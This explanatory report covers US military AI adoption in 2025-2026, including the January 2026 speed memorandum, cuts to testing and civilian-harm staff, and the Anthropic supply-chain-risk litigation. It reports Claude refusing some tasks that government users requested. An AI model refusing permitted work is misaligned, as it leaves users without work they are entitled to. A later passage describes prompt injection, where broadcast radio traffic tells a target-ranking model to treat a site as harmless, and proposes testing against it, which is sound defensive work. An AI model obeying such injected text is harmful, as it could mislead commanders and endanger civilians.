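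In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit, and commissioned four technology executives into it as lieutenant colonels. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They advise the Army on its AI strategy and on how soldiers can use AI. The Army says they have no role in its contracts.

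OpenAI's $200 million agreement followed within days, and Palantir's Army agreement later that summer. The timing is probably less troubling than it looks, because CDAO rather than the Army chose OpenAI, and officials are unlikely to have merged 75 Palantir contracts in a few weeks. Toh and Ayoub have a more serious concern, that the executives' advice could lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology even if no one discusses a contract. Sankar has said publicly that the West has lost its ability to deter China because of regulation and bureaucracy, and he now makes such arguments to the Army as one of its officers. The Army gains advice it could not otherwise afford, but it could have gotten much of the same advice from engineers who had left the industry.

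### Paid advocacy

In October 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, published an episode titled "The Manhattan Project, Take Two". Accenture Federal Services, which sells consulting and technology to government agencies, sponsored the episode, and the guest was Barnett Koven, a managing director at the company. According to the introduction, leading in "Super Intelligence" innovation "equals geopolitical power". The advertised topics included why "inaction is in and of itself risky" and how Accenture could supply a "backbone for scientific research" for the Genesis Mission.

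ChinaTalk openly thanked the sponsor, and Koven was more careful than the introduction. He called some officials' scepticism "really healthy" and warned that models trained on the public internet contain little knowledge of specialised government work. That warning also promotes his company's services, because an agency that accepts it will need someone to organise its data, which is what the company does.

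The claim about inaction may well be true even though the sponsor has an interest in it. But listeners hear the national-security framing from an expert on a respected programme, and the disclosure takes one sentence in an episode that is mostly about something else. A company that benefits from delay could sponsor an episode too, but few companies make money when the government buys nothing, so sponsored discussion will tend to favour adoption even if every guest is honest. Jacob Helberg's two jobs, at Palantir and on the commission that proposed an AI Manhattan Project, raised a similar question about which role he was speaking in.

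### The case for the contractors

The companies' defenders can argue that officials need the laboratories' expertise, since only a handful of laboratories can train a frontier model and the government cannot. Without briefings from these laboratories, officials would write worse requirements and learn about new dangers later. The companies also did not have to create the military's interest in generative AI. Pentagon staff studied it for about 18 months, from mid-2023 to December 2024, and approved it with many precautions before any of the four agreements existed. The Army was already using it to draft acquisition documents and to convert presidential orders on aid to Ukraine into lists of equipment.

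Competition has also made the models cheap for the government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, arranged ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). A few days later Claude became available to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). A year later the terms had changed but remained generous, although the companies could have raised prices steeply once agencies depended on their products. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), agencies get half-price usage and a free licence, which normally costs $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, the free licence is worth $1.8 million a year. GSA says the discounts will last more than two years.

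However, agencies now pay by usage, so their bills grow as staff come to rely on the product. The price after the discount ends will be the test of the theory that the discount is bait. Competition is also stronger among models than among the platforms that connect them to military data, where Palantir has few comparable competitors.

The complaint that older contractors were slow has considerable support. The defence industry has merged into a few large companies since the 1990s, and even Toh and Ayoub, who are critical of the newcomers, accept that this slowed innovation. Anduril won work on a combat aircraft only seven years after its founding. But hiring a commercial company does not guarantee success. Microsoft's headset left most of the soldiers who tried it with at least one physical complaint, as a congressman revealed in 2023, and auditors had found that the Army never set basic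 measures of whether soldiers would accept it. In that case the Army needed to do its own job better, and a faster supplier would not have helped. The Pentagon's spending on other transaction agreements, which are flexible and meant to attract newcomers, grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, but most of the money has gone to the largest traditional contractors.

### Telling influence from ordinary supply

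Good suppliers and suppliers that distort their customers' decisions both advise customers, send engineers, hire people who know the field and argue for their products. These activities alone therefore can't be used to tell which is happening.

The Pentagon's choice of the four laboratories is mild evidence against simple favouritism. It gave them the same ceiling and the same commitment, to the dollar. It included xAI soon after Musk and Trump had fallen out in public and Trump had threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The Pentagon seems to have wanted every leading model. Including xAI also raises doubts about the evaluation, since its Grok model had just produced a series of antisemitic comments. And equal treatment of the four companies does not rule out influence by the industry as a whole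 over the more basic choice of whether a task needs a frontier model or would be better served by simpler software or more analysts.

Better evidence probably exists in government files. Dated drafts of a requirement, with the names of those who commented, would show whether officials changed it to fit a product after a company's briefing. If a unit asked for a capability before the company's engineers arrived, the demand was its own, but if requests appear only afterwards and match the company's catalogue, the engineers are probably selling. Records of how often units try a product and give it up would also help show whether the engineers act as advisers, who should sometimes recommend against buying.

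For staff who came from industry, the useful records are lists of the meetings they missed and the decisions they signed. An auditor could then compare the competitions their former employers won with the competing products' scores in blind tests. If those companies keep winning with middling scores, it becomes hard to believe that they win because their products are better.

Lock-in is the easiest to measure. The Pentagon could require each supplier to hand over its data and interface descriptions once a year, then pay a rival to rebuild one function from them. The supplier will already have a fair idea of how much the Pentagon depends on it when they next negotiate prices, and officials could use the time and cost of the rebuild to gauge that dependence beforehand.

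## January 2026: the order for wartime speed and what it did to safety review

By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four leading AI laboratories but no common timetable for using their models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set one on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum with a classified annex. He gave officials deadlines for new projects, new models and shared data, and listed testing among the obstacles they were to remove.

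### Seven projects and one rule about risk

The Department of War memorandum starts seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single leader, who must report progress every month and have the intended users demonstrate a first version within six months, by 9 July.

| Project | Aim | An example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Drones attack the wrong vehicles |
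| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it | A civilian building appears near the top of a target list |
| Ender's Foundry | Better and faster simulations of combat | Commanders train against an enemy that behaves differently in a real war |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years | Engineers build a weapon around a misreading of enemy equipment |
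| Project Grant | AI helps to deter rivals through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments | Officials misjudge how a rival will react |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get commercial AI models | A memo contains a false statement |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over parts of office work | An agent changes the wrong record |

The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from the memorandum. They vary widely in how much harm they would do and how easily someone could repair it. Hegseth nevertheless told all seven projects to treat the risks of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk or define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intended.

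The rule is easy to defend for GenAI.mil. An error in a draft memo might waste a few hours of someone's time, and keeping the tool from three million people would probably waste far more. Whether the rule holds for Agent Network depends on how often the system makes mistakes, which officials can learn only by testing it. The rule makes no distinction between office software and targeting, though a defense secretary who thinks his staff have been too cautious for years may reasonably want a blunt default.

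Hegseth also told the Pentagon's chief AI office, CDAO, to measure how quickly the projects deploy their systems, how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on the figures for use and mission impact. Use is a poor guide to the quality of a target-ranking tool like the one in the earlier example. Officers who accept the first name on the list without reading the reasons will get through more targets, and the figures will make their headquarters look successful. The mission impact figure could correct for this, but only if CDAO counts errors.

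### New models within 30 days

CDAO must arrange with suppliers for the latest models "to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and the Pentagon will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Read strictly, the order requires only that rapid deployment be possible, so officials may still hold back a model that fails a test. But they will be under pressure not to, because their superiors are measuring speed.

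The old process cannot meet the target. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy engineering officer (Courtney, 2026), reports that all three military departments routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. A laboratory may release another model or two in that time.

Some of this delay comes from repeated work. A tool authorized for the Army's office network needs a separate assessment for use in the field. Courtney writes that if the Air Force certifies a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers start from scratch and don't have to look at the Air Force's results. Hegseth's memorandum calls for rapid "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's authorization. This is probably the memorandum's best idea, because it could save months without removing any necessary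 tests.

Testing each new model is harder to speed up. Hegseth is right that models have been getting "smarter and more robust", but a laboratory may have trained the new version largely from scratch, so it can be better on average and still worse at one narrow task. A headquarters that tested its ranking tool with last year's model therefore has only weak evidence about how the tool will behave with this year's.

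### Data and contract terms

Hegseth gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. CDAO can now order the release of any of this data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An office that refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," Hegseth said in a 12 January speech, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

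Under the order, the Pacific headquarters might get the Navy's ship-tracking records in a week instead of negotiating for a year. The records may still be incompatible with its other data, because the services label and store their data differently, and Courtney notes that the order makes data easier to find without making it compatible. Free release could also weaken testing. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI, DoDM 5000.101, requires government test data to be independent of the data the contractor trained on. If developers receive everything, testers will have no data left that wasn't available for training.

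The order directs the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. It also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Companies had used such constraints to prohibit some lawful uses, such as certain kinds of surveillance.

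A respectable argument for removing a supplier's limits is that Congress and elected officials, not a company's lawyers, should decide what the armed forces may do. But the law does not settle whether a use is wise or whether a model is good enough for it. For example, it sets no maximum error rate for a program that ranks targets. Without the supplier's limits, the Pentagon has to judge for itself whether a model suits a task, so it needs to do more of its own testing. Anthropic refused the new terms.

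Suppliers must also meet benchmarks for "model objectivity", which CDAO had 90 days to write. The memorandum says only that a model should give "objectively truthful responses" and be free of ideological tuning. A model could meet both standards and still rank targets badly, because most ranking mistakes have nothing to do with ideology.

### A board that can waive the rules

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. In his speech, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said that barriers in testing, contracting and network authorization were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

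Michael also receives the monthly reports on speed and hears the disputes over data. Another of the January memoranda makes him the department's only chief technology officer, according to Holland & Knight. Since 2025 he has supervised CDAO, which the Pentagon had set up to report directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

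Supporters see this concentration as an advantage. Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office focus on delivering AI and work much more quickly. One official can settle a dispute faster than three who have to agree, but the official responsible for delivering AI on time also decides whether to waive the checks that might delay it.

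The memorandum sets no standard for granting a waiver. It does not name the board's other members, reserve a place for testers, or require the board to tell anyone what it has waived. It also does not require anyone to explain a waiver, though an office that withholds data must explain why within a week.

Courtney, who supports the push for speed, thinks the board is the wrong tool because it deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He proposes permanent approval routes based on risk. Chatbots and other office tools would get automated approval within 72 hours, maintenance and intelligence aids would get a 15-day review, and autonomous weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. This would give office users new models well within 30 days and keep the strictest tests for systems whose mistakes do the most harm. The plan would need money and staff,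 but Courtney does not estimate the cost.

### What earlier strategies contained

The Pentagon's first AI strategy, in 2018, made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of its main aims. A 2022 plan for "Responsible AI" described careful development as a "force multiplier" and said a single ethical review before purchase would not be enough. The strategy's 2023 successor pressed for rapid adoption, but GAO found that it also covered governance, performance and monitoring, and told officials to keep following responsible security procedures.

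The January 2026 memorandum uses the phrase "test and evaluation" once, in a list of things that slow the department down. The public text does not mention civilian casualties, human control over weapons or the ethical principles of 2020. Three days later, Hegseth told an audience that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws". This definition keeps legality and security but drops the idea that someone should be able to trace how a system reached its answer and switch it off if it acts in unintended ways.

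The memorandum leaves these subjects out but does not repeal any of the policies on them. Defense One pointed out that the memorandum does not rescind the department's stated preference for human control, but warned that commanders might now interpret it in different ways. The classified annex may contain safeguards that the public version lacks.

Congress had put some of the missing material into law three weeks earlier. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 requires a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as model tampering and data leaks. It also creates a team to write standards for AI performance, testing and ethical use. The board cannot waive these statutory duties. But the team's framework is not due until June 2027, according to Courtney, almost a year after the seven projects were supposed to have something working.

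### Cuts to testers and civilian-harm staff

Hegseth had already reduced the number of people who could do independent checks. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because members did not trust what the Pentagon told them about its weapons. In a 27 May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth wrote that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

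| Measure | Before the order | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| People actually working there | 94 (82 civilian, 12 military) | 46 planned (30 civilian, 15 military, one senior leader) |
| Annual budget | About $377 million | Over $300 million less, by Hegseth's estimate |
| Weapons programmes on its oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

In news reports, the size of the cut ranged from about half to about three-quarters, mainly because some counted the people in the office and others counted authorised posts. The figure of 126 and the oversight totals come from a GAO review that Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put the civilian workforce at 118 and reported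 that the order had ended all the office's work with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that supplied much of the office's technical expertise.

Military Times describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025. If that number includes military staff, though, it is almost exactly what Hegseth ordered. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices before a stopgap spending law halted layoffs across the government in November.

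Hegseth is only partly responsible for the shorter oversight list, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But the list had never fallen below 237 in the previous four years, and the remaining staff told GAO that they now cover more weapons, often in fields they don't know well. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required testing. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

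Former officials disagreed about how much the cuts mattered. The services still run most of the tests, and some former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. Those quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that weapons might arrive sooner but feared losing an independent check. Both groups could be right for a while, because the office's opinion matters only when the services are wrong. The office also wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI, and it now has fewer people to help the services use it.

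In August 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, although the law requires the office to publish the reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. This danger is real, since a language model can compare hundreds of reports in minutes, but it justifies withholding particular findings better than it justifies withholding everything. Some of the reports had been online for years, and any foreign intelligence service could already have copied them.

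The Pentagon also cut staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved a plan for this work in August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Specialists joined the military commands to map where civilians lived, check whether targets were what analysts thought they were, and investigate mistakes. Congress wrote one part of the effort, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law. In early 2025 the Pentagon began to wind the work down. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that around 200 people had once worked on it and that former staff believed about 90 percent of the effort was gone. The 90 percent figure is unofficial, and the former staff who estimated it have reason to be angry.

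These cuts needed no waiver. A commander can still ask for advice about a school near a target, but the staff may not include anyone whose job is to raise the subject first.

### The ranking tool's second approval

Suppose the Pacific headquarters' ranking tool passed all its tests last autumn, and the laboratory releases a better model on 1 March. The headquarters then has until 31 March to install the new model.

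The old model ranked reports marked "unconfirmed" low on the list. The new one writes shorter, clearer summaries, which officers like, but it often leaves out the word "unconfirmed" and ranks those reports as if they were reliable. The table below shows how this error could get through.

| Check | Can the board waive it? | Why it misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network authorization | It can waive the procedure, but not the legal duty to protect the network | Reviewers look for intruders and leaks, not for bad rankings |
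| Replay of old cases | Yes | The new model scores higher overall, because few old cases depended on an unconfirmed report |
| Trial with officers | Yes, because Congress requires such trials only for major programmes | The board waives it to meet the target date |
| Legal review of the tool | Yes, if the tool counts as a weapon at all | Lawyers approved the tool in the autumn, and its purpose hasn't changed |
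| Decision to strike | No, because the law of war applies to every attack | The officer reads a confident summary and has no obvious reason to doubt it |

Nobody in this example breaks a rule. A careful officer would open the original report and see the word "unconfirmed", but the headquarters bought the tool because its staff had too many reports to read.

Few people would know that the trial had not taken place. Congress must receive notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, but the tool doesn't need that directive's approvals, so there would be no waiver to report. The memorandum doesn't require the board to tell the services' testers or the officers who use the tool. An officer who knew that nobody had tried the new version in realistic conditions might at least read more of the original reports.

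A better check could still fit within 30 days. The headquarters could run both models on the same incoming reports for two weeks, let officers see only the old model's list, and have analysts study every case the two ranked very differently. The analysts would probably spot the unconfirmed reports within days.

### The case for learning in use

Hegseth explained his reasoning most clearly in November 2025, when he said of weapons buying in general that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the risk of wasting money on something that doesn't work, while operational risk falls on the troops, who have to fight with whatever they have. On this view, the old system protected officials from embarrassment while soldiers waited for equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, recounts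 Michael's similar argument that the department used too little AI in the past.

Supporters also believe that tests find only some of the faults, because no laboratory can reproduce everything that tired officers do with a tool. The memorandum promises "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in "days not years". The Navy's Task Force 59, which began putting commercial drone boats to work in the Middle East in 2021, is a good precedent. Courtney credits it with greatly shortening the time between a sailor's request and a technical answer.

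These are strong arguments for trying AI early with real users, but weaker arguments for skipping tests. If a test is skipped, troops later find the faults that testers would have caught, so acquisition risk can turn into operational risk.

How much people learn from using a system depends on whether they can see its mistakes. Everyone on the pier can see a drone boat go off course. Suppose, though, that the ranking tool sorts 300 reports a day and officers examine the top ten. If it ranks a real missile launcher 200th, nobody finds out unless the launcher fires. If officers strike a building that the tool wrongly ranked in the top ten, and no one is on the ground to check, they may go on believing it was a command post. Field use would teach them a lot about whether the screen is easy to read, but much less about whether the rankings are right. To learn that, someone would have to review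 a random sample of the other 290 reports, which takes staff time the tool is supposed to save.

### What auditors found about AI testing

Many of the weaknesses in the Pentagon's testing of AI are older than the memorandum. A November 2024 report by the DoD Office of Inspector General found that two basic policy documents on CDAO's work were still in draft that June, so other officials did not clearly know what CDAO was responsible for. The inspectors thought this could keep the department from getting the full benefit of AI, so the absence of rules may have caused delay too. GAO had found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI.

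GAO's October 2026 review of Responsible AI found that seven of the ten posts in the office responsible for it were empty. The council meant to help the department's components share what they learn did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times. Officials in four components told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that more collaboration could have helped with. CDAO officials attributed the gap in meetings to other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI, and said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while their office was being reorganised. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet.

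Courtney points out that the Pentagon checks an AI system's performance and network security, but its testing manual does not require anyone to attack the model itself as an enemy would. An enemy who guessed that the ranking tool used a language model to read intercepted radio traffic could broadcast an instruction to treat a certain site as harmless, an attack called prompt injection. The tool might follow that instruction even if it had passed its performance tests. Courtney proposes making such attacks a required part of testing. He also notes that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered cover new systems but not older ones whose accuracy may be declining.

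These findings support part of Hegseth's complaint. The old system was slow, unclear and repetitive, and it still missed important dangers. But the auditors mostly found too few people and too little guidance, which a board cannot fix by granting waivers. An organisation that allows more exceptions needs more experts, because someone has to judge which exceptions are safe. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring the operational test office to oversee fast-track and classified programmes, which would protect at least some of the office's work from being waived.

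### Results so far

The best-documented result is that far more people are using AI. Michael said GenAI.mil had 80,000 users in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. He cited an annual report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. Those are his own figures, and he did not say how many of the five hours would go to checking the draft.

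The projects have also moved quickly. In June, CDAO chose 25 companies from 133 submissions to demonstrate or observe autonomous systems alongside military operators at a five-day Swarm Forge event in Florida, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026).

On 25 June, two weeks before its deadline, the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a system close to the invented ranking tool. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders a set of options "within seconds", according to *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon said that people would keep authority over targeting decisions and that the system would undergo rigorous testing and operational evaluation. This promise suggests that officials still value testing for this kind of AI, despite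 what the memorandum says about blockers. But in the announcement, the Pentagon described the tests as still to come and gave no error rate.

User numbers and launch dates measure speed, but they don't show whether decisions have improved or how many mistakes the new systems make. CDAO reports deployment times to the deputy secretary and to Michael every month, but the memorandum doesn't provide for publishing them. No public count of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers has come to light either. Without one, people outside the Pentagon investigating a mistaken strike would struggle to find out whether someone had waived a test that might have prevented it.

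## February to December 2026: the dispute over who may limit military use

The January order to buy AI only on "any lawful use" terms put the Pentagon in conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. By the end of September, Anthropic had won in one federal court and lost in another, and the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to competitors' models.

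### Two limits

Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026, the military rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Pentagon officials did not at first treat these limits as a danger. They gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement with the company while both limits were in force.

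In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered. For example, an agency can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a language model could turn millions of them into profiles of individual people. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology later supported Anthropic in court.

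Neither limit would have stopped the Pacific headquarters from using Claude in its ranking tool, because an officer still picks the targets. But Michael worried that there would be no time to get an exception during a missile attack. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get one. He also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court record shows no attempt to stop it.

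### The deadline and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military needs it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

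The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would stop a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Agencies with little or no role in defence, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, cut off access within days.

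The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designations the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designations the same day.

### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. It said it had kept three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon accepted these limits, although two of them sound the same as Anthropic's.

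OpenAI defined these limits differently. Its published terms allow use for all lawful purposes and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to law or policy would not loosen the limit. But Directive 3000.09 already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so this limit is much weaker than a refusal to take part. After criticism, OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance in early March by adding wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data.

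OpenAI also relies on practical controls. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safety software, and involves staff with security clearances. Outsiders cannot check how much power these controls give the company, because the government redacted the contract's section on oversight. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater".

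Google's terms appear to be looser. In April The Information reported that Google's classified agreement allows use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly states that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard in February, according to press reports. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Reflection AI.

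OpenAI and Google can therefore say they kept limits, and the Pentagon can say it has the final word on lawful use. Both can be true because the companies' limits mostly follow existing law and policy, or state an intention. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the government considered lawful.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

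| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
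| Result | Judge blocked the designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August | Judges left the exclusion in force on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September, by 2 to 1 |

Congress wrote the first law in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military systems. The second, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, normally requires officials to notify a supplier and let it respond before they exclude it. Officials can act first if national security makes the matter urgent, and Hegseth declared that it did.

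### California: the government had to show evidence

In March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's directive and the first designation. When she made her final ruling in August, she had the government's full record, and the government's main justification had failed.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's technical staff explained in sworn statements that the company could not do this. Once it delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, they said, it cannot see the questions users ask, change the model or switch it off. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against these statements and stopped relying on Michael's claim.

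Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future model that testers would struggle to find, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this way than any other "black box" AI. Their remaining argument was that the government did not trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that Congress had not given the Secretary power to treat a company as a potential saboteur because it bargained stubbornly and explained its reasons in public.

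The argument about hidden changes also conflicts with Hegseth's January target of fielding new models within 30 days. If testers cannot reliably find a harmful change in a model from a company they already distrust, 30 days seems very short for testing any company's model.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the legal test, the company first had to show that protected speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company became hostile "through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin did not believe this, since the limits had caused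 no such concern for two years and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to the committees discussed none. His order to contractors was worse, because the government admitted that no statute authorised it. Hegseth never withdrew the order, although Justice Department lawyers had already told the court that contractors could use Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

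Lin agreed with the government that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and none of her orders required it to buy Claude.

### Washington: the judges deferred

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the second designation while the court considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. National-security framing largely decided the question at this stage. Court interference in wartime seemed risky enough that the judges did not need to find that Claude was dangerous.

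The appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas, joined by Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. In their reading, the law requires no bad motive because it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

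They also said the risk seemed real because Claude had already refused some tasks that government users had requested, and a disagreement over an overseas operation had left officials unsure what the contract allowed. Katsas wrote that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, but a model could still arrive with limits that no contract mentions, because refusals come from training, which happens before delivery. The known example is weak evidence for this worry. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. For military use, the obvious safeguard is to test whether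 Claude refuses the tasks officers need, and the Pentagon already tests each version before deployment.

Henderson objected that the majority had taken one word out of context. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and judges often read a general phrase in light of the words around it. For example, nobody would think a museum's rule not to "scratch, smear or otherwise alter" a painting applies to its restorer. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

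The majority points out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which is a good textual answer. It is less convincing on where the law stops. Under its reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a risk, according to a National Law Review summary of the ruling. So could OpenAI, which also trains its models to refuse some requests. If nearly every AI supplier meets the definition, the Secretary decides which of them the Pentagon excludes.

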